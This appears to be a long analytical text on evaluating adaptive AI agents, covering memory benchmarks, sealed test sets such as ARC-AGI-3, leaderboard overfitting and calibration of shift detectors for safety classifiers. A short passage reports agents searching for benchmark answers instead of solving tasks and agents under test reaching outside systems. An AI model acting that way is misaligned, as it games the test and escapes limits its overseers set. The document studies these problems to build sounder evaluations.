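An agent's own past work can also mislead it. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a probe, a task that the agent repeats at intervals while working through other tasks. Only the other tasks update its memory. The researchers labeled each task as helpful or harmful to a given probe by showing the solved task to three language models as a single example and checking whether it raised or lowered their scores on the probe.

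Each sequence begins with the probe, five helpful warm-up tasks, and the probe again. The agent then gets 100 tasks, of which 70% are helpful in one condition and 70% are harmful in the other. The probe is repeated every 6 to 12 tasks. The researchers built 50 sequences for each condition and ran each one five times, with eight memory systems and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model throughout.

They report forgetting as the average of all falls below the score after the warm-up, and backward transfer as the average of all rises above it. An erratic agent gets high values for both, so the difference between them is more informative. From the published measures,

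later change = backward transfer − forgetting

warm-up gain = forward transfer − later change

where forward transfer is the average later probe score minus the very first one. On programming tasks, this gives the following changes in percentage points:

| Memory system | Helpful: warm-up gain | Helpful: later change | Harmful: warm-up gain | Harmful: later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 RAG (plain retrieval) | +6.0 | −5.3 | +20.0 | −14.9 |
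| HippoRAG-v2 (retrieval) | −0.4 | +5.0 | +17.2 | −10.2 |
| AWM (workflows) | −2.0 | −2.7 | −1.2 | −7.2 |
| AutoSkill (skills) | +6.8 | −0.1 | +7.2 | −0.5 |

The agents with retrieval lost far more after harmful histories, but they had also gained more beforehand. Both conditions start with five helpful tasks, from which plain retrieval gained 20 points in the harmful condition and 6 in the other. The probes in the two conditions were evidently not equally easy to improve on, which makes the losses harder to compare. Plain retrieval also finished further above its starting score in the harmful condition (5.1 points, against 0.7 in the other).

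The labels also worked less well for multi-turn tool-use tasks, where seven of the eight agents forgot slightly less after harmful histories than after helpful ones. A task that misleads a model when shown as a single example may not mislead an agent that stores it in another form.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence. The researchers ran the same probe before, between and after two blocks of five tasks, using every combination of helpful and harmful blocks. A helpful first block raised all eight agents' scores. A harmful first block lowered four agents' scores, including a 14.7-point drop for plain retrieval, but the other four still improved. When a helpful block followed a harmful one, seven of the eight recovered. Because the blocks are the same size, the amount of experience can't explain these differences.

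Task order can also change how agents rank. In a preliminary test, four agents worked through the same 50 tasks in two orders, and the agent with the best average score in one order had the worst in the other.

### When plain context beats a memory system

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether dedicated memory systems do better than keeping the whole conversation in the model's input. Its six domains include software engineering, poker and sales forecasting. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, and scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

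The researchers compare each system with itself starting fresh on every item:

normalized gain = (score with experience − score starting fresh) / (maximum score − score starting fresh)

Normalized reward uses the same formula, but with plain GPT-5.4's fresh-start score in place of each system's own. The table gives averages over the six domains, in percent.

| Model and memory | Reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|
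| Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain context | 22.3 | 25.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 3.5 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.4, plain context | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 15.1 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE (a playbook of lessons) | 4.6 | 8.6 |

Plain context clearly beat the notepad and ACE. Its advantage over Mem0 is doubtful, because the gains are equal and the intervals for reward overlap widely. Mem0's reward is lower because it started lower, and the system around its memory seems to have made the model slightly worse from the start.

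The sequences also favoured plain context because they contain only tens of items. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments may last much longer. Once a history no longer fits in the model's input, an agent has to drop or compress some of it. Claude Code, which compresses its history automatically, still gained 23.9% with Sonnet 4.6, so compression doesn't have to hurt performance much.

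### Developing on short histories and testing on long ones

A claim about long histories requires scores at several lengths. *PATH-Bench* reports the probe score for its first 12 appearances, which span roughly 90 tasks after the warm-up. Yang and colleagues conclude that performance erodes progressively as experience accumulates. In the harmful condition, however, plain retrieval ended 14.3 points below its score after the warm-up and averaged 14.9 points below it across all later probes. A steady decline would have made the average loss about half the final loss, so most of the drop probably came in the first few intervals. An early drop and a steady decline would lead to different scores after 1,000 tasks.

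An average over lengths can hide the opposite problem too. Suppose developers tune two calendar assistants on histories of 50 and 100 bookings, and a tester withholds the longer ones. These success rates are invented:

| Bookings in history | 50 | 100 | 200 (held out) | 400 (held out) | 800 (held out) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 80 | 78 | 76 | 74 | 72 | 76 |
| Assistant B | 84 | 84 | 83 | 73 | 56 | 76 |

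An office that plans to keep its assistant for years should choose A, even though B performs better during development and their averages are equal. Even the full curve doesn't show how either assistant would perform after 5,000 bookings.

The tester should lengthen a history by adding older bookings at the start, so that recent events stay the same, and should use the same test tasks at every length. If 10% of the notes are outdated at every length, the number of outdated notes grows with the history. The tester should therefore plot one curve with that number held fixed and another with the percentage held fixed. Each length also needs several independent histories, because one misleading note can affect every task tested with the same history.

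Scores along a sequence don't automatically form such a curve. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks of five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best agent passed 47.7% of all levels and completed 23.3% of the tasks. An agent with a constant 76% chance of passing any level it reached would pass about 47% of levels and complete 25% of tasks, so the totals are close to what we would expect if experience made no difference. The benchmark also lets a tester start at a later level with prepared files. A tester could therefore compare scores on the fifth level with and without the usual earlier work.

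### Old memory, new tool

Qian and colleagues say no one has tested whether an agent adapts to a fixed tool change while its memory and habits still reflect the old interface. The GitLab upgrade came close to testing this, but it didn't isolate the effect of the old notes, because only the agents that started with no notes could keep what they learned.

The example that Qian and colleagues propose wouldn't isolate them either. Their power user has outdated privacy assumptions as well as old tool notes and skills, and the update changes a privacy rule as well as a tool. This is realistic, but a difference between the power user and the light user could have several causes. (Their paper does include numbers for such users, but these come from simulated policies with assumed chances of repair.)

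A two-by-two test changes only the tool and the notes about it. Suppose each version of the calendar assistant attempts the same 100 bookings, with these invented results:

| | Neutral notes | Notes describing `duration` |
|---|---|---|
| Old tool, which accepts `duration` | 80 | 88 |
| New tool, which requires `length` | 72 | 55 |

A tester who followed only the assistant with tool notes would see its score fall by 33 points after the update. With neutral notes it falls by 8, so the change of tool alone explains 8 of the 33. The other 25 are the interaction between the old notes and the new tool:

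(55 − 72) − (88 − 80) = −17 − 8 = −25

The −17 measures how much the notes hurt on the new tool, and the 8 measures how much they used to help. A company deciding whether to delete the notes needs the −17, because the benefit is gone whether it deletes them or not.

The neutral notes should match the tool notes in number and length, as in the tool-drift study. The rest of the memory should be identical in all four cells. The model should also be the same, because passing memory from one model to another has its own effects. The tester should switch off any detector that removes outdated notes and apply the same rules for learning during the test in every cell. The tester should count cases where the assistant asks for confirmation instead of booking separately from wrong bookings.

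The whole test should run twice. In one run, the tool rejects `duration` with an error. In the other, it ignores `duration` and books a default hour, which is a silent failure and so harder to notice.

If the bookings were independent, the 95% interval for the interaction would run from about −42 to −8 points. Using the same bookings in every cell would probably narrow the interval. But all 100 bookings come from one user's history and one change to one tool, so a general claim requires repeating the test with other users and other kinds of change.

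## Sealed test sets: ARC-AGI-3 and what secrecy protects

Once a tester publishes the change from `duration` to `length`, a developer can write the new name into the calendar assistant's instructions, and the test no longer shows whether the assistant can adapt. A sealed test set is meant to prevent this. Someone other than the developers keeps the cases, runs the agent on them and publishes only the results. One well-documented example is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games from ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation François Chollet and Mike Knoop started in 2024.

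### Three sets of games

An ARC-AGI-3 game comes without instructions. At each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and presses a key or clicks a cell. It has to work out what its actions do and how to win, then apply what it has learned to harder levels. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), divides the games into three sets.

| Set | Games | Who runs the agent | Who has access to the games |
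|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone | Everyone |
| Semi-private | 55 | ARC Prize, through the model company's API | ARC Prize, but the games pass through the company's servers |
| Fully private | 55 | ARC Prize, for its competition | A few trusted partners |

ARC Prize tests companies' models on the semi-private games through APIs, the interfaces that let outside programs use a model. It makes the companies agree to retain no data from these games, but admits that some may leak over time. Outsiders can inspect ARC Prize's testing code, model settings, scores and costs.

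For each level that the agent completes, its score is roughly

(actions a typical successful human needed / actions the agent needed)²

so an agent that takes 20 actions where a person took 10 gets 25%. Later levels count for more. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the agent solved 60% of the games.

Scores on the public set prove very little. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on it by replaying human moves. Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade* describes agents that also reached 100%, after reusing what they had saved in earlier runs. One of them started with knowledge that a different model had collected. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports coding agents that came close to the maximum, but claims only that the public set is saturated. Two of the models it used came out after the games were public, so their training data may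 have included the games.

The earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and 2, also had hidden tasks. Both used static puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids, and the hidden puzzles resembled the public ones. ARC Prize argues that a company could therefore prepare a model for the hidden puzzles without seeing them, by generating millions of similar ones and training on those. As evidence, it cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of colours although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC data in training, but it does not show how much that raised its score.

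Keeping earlier test sets secret had hidden the individual tasks but not the family they came from. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore gave the private games mechanics that overlap little with those of the public games. It also checked that the games differ from each other. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Designers of tool changes could use a similar rule to decide whether two changes belong to the same family.

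The foundation also hired researchers to write harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the rest of the public set. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. Neither game is among the three that ARC Prize names as targets, so the example shows only that a harness can help on some games it wasn't written for and not on others. It doesn't establish ARC Prize's conclusion that performance on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

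### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses and got very different results. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. OpenAI's features preserve Astra's private reasoning between turns and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at each level of reasoning effort.

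| Reasoning effort | Standard: score (%) | Provider Adapter: score (%) | Standard: cost ($ thousands) | Provider Adapter: cost ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |

The games were equally secret under both harnesses. The 37-point gap between the best scores is too large to be due to chance. Even if every game had scored either 0 or 100%, a score of 62.7% over 55 games would have a standard error of only about 6.5 points.

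OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set with the official harness and 38.3% with two settings changed. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI argued that tests should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize replied that standard settings keep comparisons between companies fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

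Both arguments are reasonable. A company that has chosen Astra and will use OpenAI's memory features should care about the Provider Adapter scores, while one choosing between providers may prefer the Standard scores. ARC Prize now reports both. Its April paper ruled out harnesses for official scores to avoid rewarding preparation for this particular benchmark. OpenAI's two settings are general product features, so allowing them conflicts less with that aim than allowing a harness with advice about puzzle games would.

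Readers still have to match each score to its harness. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is the fair figure to compare. The number of attempts can also differ. Claude Opus 5 held the previous record, 30.16%, but according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a short testing window allowed only one effort level. Astra's figure is the best of six. This difference can't explain a 32-point lead, but it could easily change which of two close scores is higher.

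Scores kept rising during the autumn. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon in October, then 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for GPT-6.2 in November. These scores may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%, because the harnesses may differ. Smaller models remained far behind, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%, so the games can still separate weaker systems from stronger ones.

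High scores on sealed games are good evidence that a model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, but the model may still have trained on many invented lookalikes, which secrecy about the test can't prevent. The Standard harness keeps notes only within one game, so it tests whether a model learns while playing, but not whether experience from one game helps or harms it in the next.

### When keeping the secret changes the agent

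An operator can send sealed tasks to the agent or run the agent where the tasks are stored, and either choice can change what the test measures. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reported 76.1% on the public tasks and an official 72.9% on the semi-private ones. The official run used an OpenAI mode that retains no data, which also switched off tool calls. Land lists this as one possible reason for the lower score, along with unstable servers and the new tasks.

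Chance alone could also produce that gap. If each set has 120 independent tasks and the solver gets 75% right, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 120) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 points.

ARC Prize's current policy accepts an ARC-AGI-2 result if the two scores differ by at most three points. By this calculation, an honest solver's scores would differ by more than that over half the time. Matching the difficulty of the two sets reduces the variation, but three points still looks strict.

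If the agent runs on the organisers' machines, the tasks don't have to pass through the company's servers. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers run competitors' programs on four graphics processors for at most 12 hours, without internet access, so models that companies offer only through an API can't take part. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that the open model Qwen3.8-27B can generate about 21 million tokens (pieces of text) within these limits, or 62,000 for each test input. That is enough for one long attempt at each input, but not for a second of the same length.

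The operator of a sealed test also has to control what an adaptive agent saves. If the calendar assistant runs on its developer's computer, it can save every sealed task in its memory, and the set is no longer secret. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn over a long series of tasks, therefore brings the learner's code to its private tasks and never sends the tasks to the developer. The researchers began with 98 candidate rules for the first private set and kept 50. To check that the rules were new, they ran each rule's solver on 1,920 public ARC tasks and dropped the six candidates that matched at least one.

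### How repeated scoring spoils a sealed set

Developers can learn from a sealed set without reading a single task, because every score tells them something. Suppose a developer submits 100 versions of the calendar assistant to a sealed test of 400 bookings. Each version is really 50% accurate, and their errors are independent. The standard error of one score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

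The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The best score is therefore expected to be too high by

2.5 × 2.51 ≈ 6.3 points.

The developer announces an assistant with 56% accuracy, and on 400 new bookings it is expected to score 50%.

| Versions scored | Expected excess with 400 bookings | With 100 bookings |
|---|---|---|
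| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 16.2 |

Real versions of one assistant usually fail many of the same tasks, which reduces the excess. If ρ is the correlation between their scoring errors, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it to about three points. (The same kind of selection occurs when someone chooses an alarm threshold on the test data.)

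A developer can also exploit the scores on purpose. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on contests with yes-or-no answers. A competitor submits random answer sheets, keeps those that score above half, and takes their majority vote on each question. With 100 sheets and 400 questions, about 50 sheets survive, with an average score of 52%. Their majority vote would score about 61%, even though the competitor never read a question. A developer who keeps every edit that raises the sealed score is doing something similar more slowly, although bookings don't have yes-or-no answers.

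### Limiting what each score reveals

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, updates a competitor's posted score only if a new submission beats it by a set margin, and rounds the new score to a multiple of that margin. If the posted score is 50% and the margin is five points, a submission that scores 53% leaves the posted score unchanged, and one that scores 56% is posted as 55%. The attack now fails because nearly all the random sheets produce the same posted score, so the competitor can't tell which ones did slightly better than half.

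The Ladder does much less about ordinary selection. In the example above, the best of the 100 versions would probably still appear as 55%, five points too high. Its guarantee is also weak for small tests. For k submissions and n test items, the bound on the error is proportional to

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

which is about 0.30 for 100 submissions and 400 items. Ignoring constants, this allows an error of 30 percentage points. Even with 40,000 items it would be about seven points. The bound describes a worst case, so the usual error should be much smaller.

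*The reusable holdout* (Dwork and colleagues, 2015) proposes giving developers their practice score unless it is misleading. The operator compares the agent's score on the practice material with its score on the sealed set. If the difference is below a threshold, the operator returns the practice score, and the developer learns only that the sealed score is close to it. If the difference is larger, the operator returns the sealed score with random noise added and counts this against a fixed limit on such answers. The operator also adds noise to the threshold, which makes it harder for developers to find the exact sealed score by trying many small changes.

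In one experiment, Dwork and colleagues used data with random labels, which no method can predict with better than 50% accuracy. When they repeatedly used an ordinary holdout to choose variables, the reported accuracy was above 63%. With the reusable holdout, it stayed close to 50%.

This method suits a test of new instances better than a test of new families. It assumes that the practice and sealed material are similar, so that a large difference between an agent's scores on the two suggests overfitting. ARC-AGI-3's private games are deliberately different, so many agents that had not overfit would still exceed the threshold and quickly use up the budget.

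A tester with a few hundred tasks is usually better off allowing few submissions and scoring the chosen version once more on fresh tasks. ARC Prize takes roughly this approach when it tells companies not to use its tests for development.

### Agents that look for the answers

Agents with web access can search for a public test themselves. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. In the logs, they found agents that searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, instead of solving the task. A tester who saw only the final score would count a copied answer as a success.

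A model can also learn the answers in training. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and their solutions are public. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that found leading models had been trained on some of the problems, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Blocking web access during the test wouldn't prevent this.

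A sealed test set has to be kept from the agent as well as the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test reached outside systems, as METR reported in August in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. ARC Prize leaves web search off partly because a model's search query could itself leak a semi-private task onto the web.

### Letting outsiders write the changes

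Sealing the tasks doesn't help much if the developers can guess every kind of change. The US defence research agency DARPA tried to address this with SAIL-ON, a programme it announced in 2019. Some research teams built test worlds and wrote unexpected changes to them. Other teams, which had not seen the changes, built agents that had to notice and handle them. The worlds included Monopoly, a game based on Minecraft, and CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The programme's manager, Ted Senator, compared the task to playing chess when the rules change halfway through.

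The arrangement comes closer than most benchmarks to testing Chollet's developer-aware generalisation. The competing teams knew which worlds to prepare for and had a shared classification of possible changes, so the test wasn't fully blind. A team that knows an opponent's behaviour might change can make general preparations without knowing the details.

For the calendar assistant, another team would write the changes, one of which might be the approval step, before the developers handed over the assistant with its notes saved. That team should know what the assistant is for, so that the changes are realistic, but not which changes it has practised on or where it is weak. Otherwise the team could unintentionally make the test easier or harder.

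### Sealing schedules and scoring rules

A secret change can still arrive at a predictable time. If the developers know that the tool changes every 50 bookings, they can tell the assistant to reread every tool description at bookings 51, 101 and 151. It would then do well on the test but miss a change at booking 73 in real use. The timing of any return to an earlier version of the tool needs to be secret too, since an assistant could keep old notes only as long as the test requires.

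Scoring rules are harder to seal. Suppose the test counts a booking as correct if a 30-minute meeting appears at 10:00, without checking for duplicates. A developer who knows this can have the assistant book the meeting twice, once with `duration` and once with `length`. Hiding the exact checks prevents that, but hiding the whole rule would be unfair because developers wouldn't know whether the user minds extra tool calls, questions or delays.

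A reasonable compromise is to publish the success criteria and their weights but keep the specific checks sealed. ARC Prize publishes its rule about wasted actions, but OpenAI notes that the models aren't told how ARC-AGI-3 will score them. Leaving the rule out of the prompt has only a limited effect, because a developer could still train a model to waste fewer actions.

The tester should also set the harness, the effort levels, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing which result to publish before the test begins. A company that could choose between Astra's two harnesses after seeing the results could change its reported score by 37 points.

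### Errors, trust and ageing

Secrecy hurts quality because outsiders can't find mistakes in tasks they can't read. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. An outside researcher could have found the same faults, since everything was public. In a sealed set, these faults would look like failures by the agents.

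The operator can find some errors without publishing anything. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each ARC-AGI-3 game and kept only games that at least two of them completed. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and that between them they solved every task. Such trials are good evidence that the tasks are possible, but weaker evidence that the scoring accepts every valid solution, particularly for office work, where a request may have several good answers.

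Outsiders also can't check how difficult the hidden games are. In its April paper, ARC Prize calls the private games significantly more difficult than the public ones, but its current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the leaderboard, fit the paper's description. One model's scores can't settle which set is harder, but the answer affects how ARC Prize can detect leaks. Its policy treats a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores as a possible warning. If the semi-private games are easier, a leak would widen the gap instead, because semi-private scores would already be higher. Neither change would be visible if scores were near 100%.

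Outsiders also have to trust the operator. AI companies are among the foundation's donors, though ARC Prize says that they get no access to sealed tasks and no influence over testing. It also says that staff with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about it. An academic panel reviews the methods but not individual results. Outsiders can check some things because the rules and costs are published. For example, the policy limits a semi-private run to $10,000, but each of Astra's 12 runs cost more than $17,000, and the policy gives no reason for the exception.

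Before the test, an operator can publish a hash of the task files, which is a short fingerprint computed from them. When the operator later releases the files, anyone can recompute the hash to check that nobody has swapped the tasks. The operator should add a long random string to the files before hashing them. Otherwise, a developer who suspects that the new field is `span` could compute the hash for that guess and see whether it matches. A hash doesn't show that the tasks are fair, or that the operator ran the agent it claims to have run.

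*GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that work with private information on screens, deals with part of this by keeping a record of each evaluation that fixes the versions of the data, code, prompts and judging model. Developers receive only overall scores. People can ask for their data to be removed from the set, so even a sealed set may have to change. A changelog and a new hash would then show that two scores come from different versions. An outside auditor with access to the tasks and logs could check the remaining points, but each person given access adds a small risk of a leak.

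Releasing retired tasks lets anyone check them for errors, though too late to correct decisions based on the scores. It also ends their use as a secret test, so the operator needs new tasks, perhaps sooner than planned. ARC Prize aims to release a new version roughly once a year, but the best Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in the spring to 62.7% in September.

Regularly replacing the test set leaves fewer tasks for each result, which makes each result less precise. With accuracy near 50%, using 400 sealed bookings at once gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Using 100 a year for four years gives each yearly result a standard error of 5 points. The yearly sets may also differ in difficulty, so the tester should run at least one unchanged agent on both the old and new sets. If the calendar assistant improves from 60% to 70% while the unchanged agent goes from 50% to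 58%, most of the apparent progress probably comes from an easier test.

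## Shift detectors: why thresholds must be fixed before the test

A sealed test can show how an agent copes with a change, but in daily use the agent must first notice the change. Some adaptive agents use a shift detector to decide when to relearn. For example, Wu and colleagues' method starts a new segment of stored data when it detects a change, and SKILL.nb retires workflows that need too many repairs. Each uses a threshold, and a developer who sets it after seeing the test data can make a poor detector look good.

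### Counting failed bookings

Suppose the calendar assistant counts its failures after every 20 bookings. This count is the detector's statistic, and the threshold is the count at which the detector raises an alarm, such as six. A false alarm is one raised when nothing has changed. The delay is the number of bookings between a change and the first alarm after it.

If 10% of bookings normally fail, the chance of six or more failures in 20 is about 1%. That sounds safe, but the assistant keeps checking. With a false-alarm chance of exactly 1% at each of 200 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

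1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

To keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole stream at 5%, the chance at each check would have to be about 0.026%, or one in 3,900.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. The figures in the table are for a tool change assumed to raise the failure rate from 10% to 40% at the start of a batch of 20.

| Failures needed for an alarm | False-alarm chance, one check | False-alarm chance, 200 checks | Average delay (bookings) |
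|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.1% | 90% | 23 |
| 7 | 0.24% | 38% | 27 |
| 8 | 0.04% | 8% | 34 |
| 9 | 0.006% | 1% | 49 |

The right row depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If the assistant only rereads a tool description after an alarm, seven may be fine. If it deletes its notes, nine is probably better. Either way, a report should give the false-alarm rate and the delay at the same threshold, and the stream length that the false-alarm rate applies to.

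### What hindsight does to both measures

Suppose a developer runs the detector on 20 no-shift streams and then sets the threshold just above the highest count in any of them. The reported false-alarm rate is zero. But a new stream is as likely as any of the other 20 to have the highest count of the 21, so the real rate is about 1/21, or 5%.

The delay can look too short for a similar reason. With a threshold of eight, the delay varies from stream to stream with a standard deviation of about 22 bookings, so an average over 20 shifted streams has a standard error of about five. If the developer tries ten equally good versions of the detector and their errors are independent, the best average will be about 7.6 bookings too short. The developer reports a delay of 26 bookings, and users get 34. (Repeated scoring of agents on a sealed set inflates their results in the same way.)

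Using the test results both to set thresholds and to pick the fastest version makes things worse. The version that looks fastest is more likely to have a threshold that came out low by chance, so its real false-alarm rate is probably above 5%. A developer who can see all the results can also place the threshold between the noisiest unchanged stream and the quietest shifted one, and report a detector that makes no mistakes.

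### 800 tests with paired no-shift streams

A good test of a detector therefore needs a threshold rule chosen in advance and streams in which nothing changes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) used both. Safety classifiers score prompts for harmfulness so that a company can block dangerous requests. They aren't agents, but monitoring them raises the same problems.

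The experiment combined four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds, giving 800 test cells. In each cell, the classifier scored 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known attempts to get round a model's safety rules. The detector compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, which compares the share of scores below a cutoff in each set and takes the largest difference across all cutoffs. For example, if 95% of the first scores and 60% of the latest ones are below 0.5, the distance is at least 0.35.

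Leong recorded the highest KS distance in each of 50 no-shift streams and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these values, aiming for false alarms in about 3% of streams. Using each stream's maximum accounts for the many checks within a stream. A plan committed before the experiment specified the percentile and the number of seeds, although it called for 3,600 cells.

Each cell also had a paired control, a stream of 500 harmless prompts with no shift. A cell counted as a validated detection only if the first alarm on the shifted stream came after the shift and the control raised no alarm. The detector met this standard in 694 of 800 cells (86.8%). The average delay was 39.7 prompts with the smaller window.

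All 800 shifted streams eventually produced an alarm, so the detector would have scored 100% without the controls and the check on timing. Of the 106 failures, 68 had an alarm before the shift and 45 had an alarm on the control, including seven that had both.

The false-alarm rate on the controls ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%. The pre-shift portion of each shifted stream gives a second estimate of this rate, since nothing had changed there either.

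| Classifier | Controls with an alarm | Shifted streams with an alarm before the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Text-Moderation | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| DeBERTa | 9.5% | 13.0% |

Text-Moderation's rate is four times higher in the second column. One likely reason is that the controls came from the same pool of prompts as the calibration streams, while the shifted streams began with prompts from another pool. Every control contained the same 500 prompts as the first calibration stream. Leong acknowledges that the rates on the controls are therefore not an independent estimate.

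The detection rate is high partly because the task is easy, since the stream switches completely from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only some of the later prompts were shifted, the KS detector caught four streams out of five only when the shifted share reached 20%, and it took about 365 prompts to do so. The study also measures only whether the scores changed, not whether the classifiers became less accurate.

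### How uncertain is a threshold from 50 streams?

The 97th percentile of 50 values falls near the second-highest, so one or two unusual streams largely determine the threshold. Suppose the threshold is exactly the second-highest maximum from n independent streams. The real false-alarm rate on new streams then follows a Beta(2, n − 1) distribution, with an average of

2/(n + 1) = 2/51 ≈ 3.9%.

The 95% range runs from 0.5% to 10.7%, so someone who follows this procedure correctly could easily end up with a detector that alarms on one unchanged stream in 200, or on one in ten. All four rates on the controls fall within this range, so chance variation in the thresholds could explain the differences between the classifiers. Leong notes the problem but does not test this explanation.

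With 1,000 independent no-shift streams, the range would narrow to between about 2% and 4%. This calculation assumes independence, but Leong cut all 50 streams from one pool of 1,000 prompts, which is only enough for two non-overlapping streams of 500. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger than calculated.

The choice between reasonable calibration rules can change how often a detector catches a shift. In a test where a fifth of the later prompts were shifted, the KS detector caught the shift in 87% of streams when its threshold was set from 30 no-shift streams of 500 prompts each. The rate fell to 73% with 30 no-shift streams of 800 prompts, and to 67% with 200 streams of 800 prompts. A developer who compared all three thresholds after the test could justify choosing any of them.

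A threshold's false-alarm rate also holds only for streams about as long as those used to set it. A 3% chance of a false alarm over 500 prompts becomes about 46% over 10,000, assuming each stretch of 500 is independent.

Observing no false alarms doesn't remove the uncertainty either. Another detector in the study raised none on 40 no-shift streams. For zero alarms in n independent streams, the upper end of the exact 95% interval is

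1 − 0.025^(1/n),

which is 8.8% for 40 streams. Zero alarms in 599 streams would lower it to 0.6%.

### Testing again after every observation

Some teams skip calibration and run an ordinary significance test each time new data arrive. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the effect of this for companies that use a language model (the judge) to grade their product. If the average grade falls, the product may be worse, or the provider may have changed the judge.

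Li monitored the judge using a fixed set of 200 human-graded answers, called anchors. After every fifth ordinary item, the judge regraded one anchor, and the detector compared the gap between the judge's grade and the human grade with the original average gap. Each stream had 1,200 items, so it included about 240 checks.

Li compared three detectors on 60 streams from each of two datasets, one of assistant answers and one of summaries. After every new anchor grade, the rolling z-test compares recent gaps with the baseline at the 5% level. Page–Hinkley adds up deviations from the baseline and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, which Li set using 60 separate no-shift streams. The third detector, the betting test, needs no calibration streams. The last column is for a real change of judge, from one Gemini model to a slightly more lenient one.

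| Detector | False alarms: answers / summaries | Lenient judge detected: answers / summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% |
| Betting test | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% |

The z-test raised an alarm on every changed stream, but that rate overstates how well it detects changes, because the alarm came before the change on 16 of the 60 answer streams and 10 of the 60 summary streams. If one stream in ten changes, only about 13% of the answer streams that the z-test flags would contain a change, compared with roughly three-quarters of those that the betting test flags.

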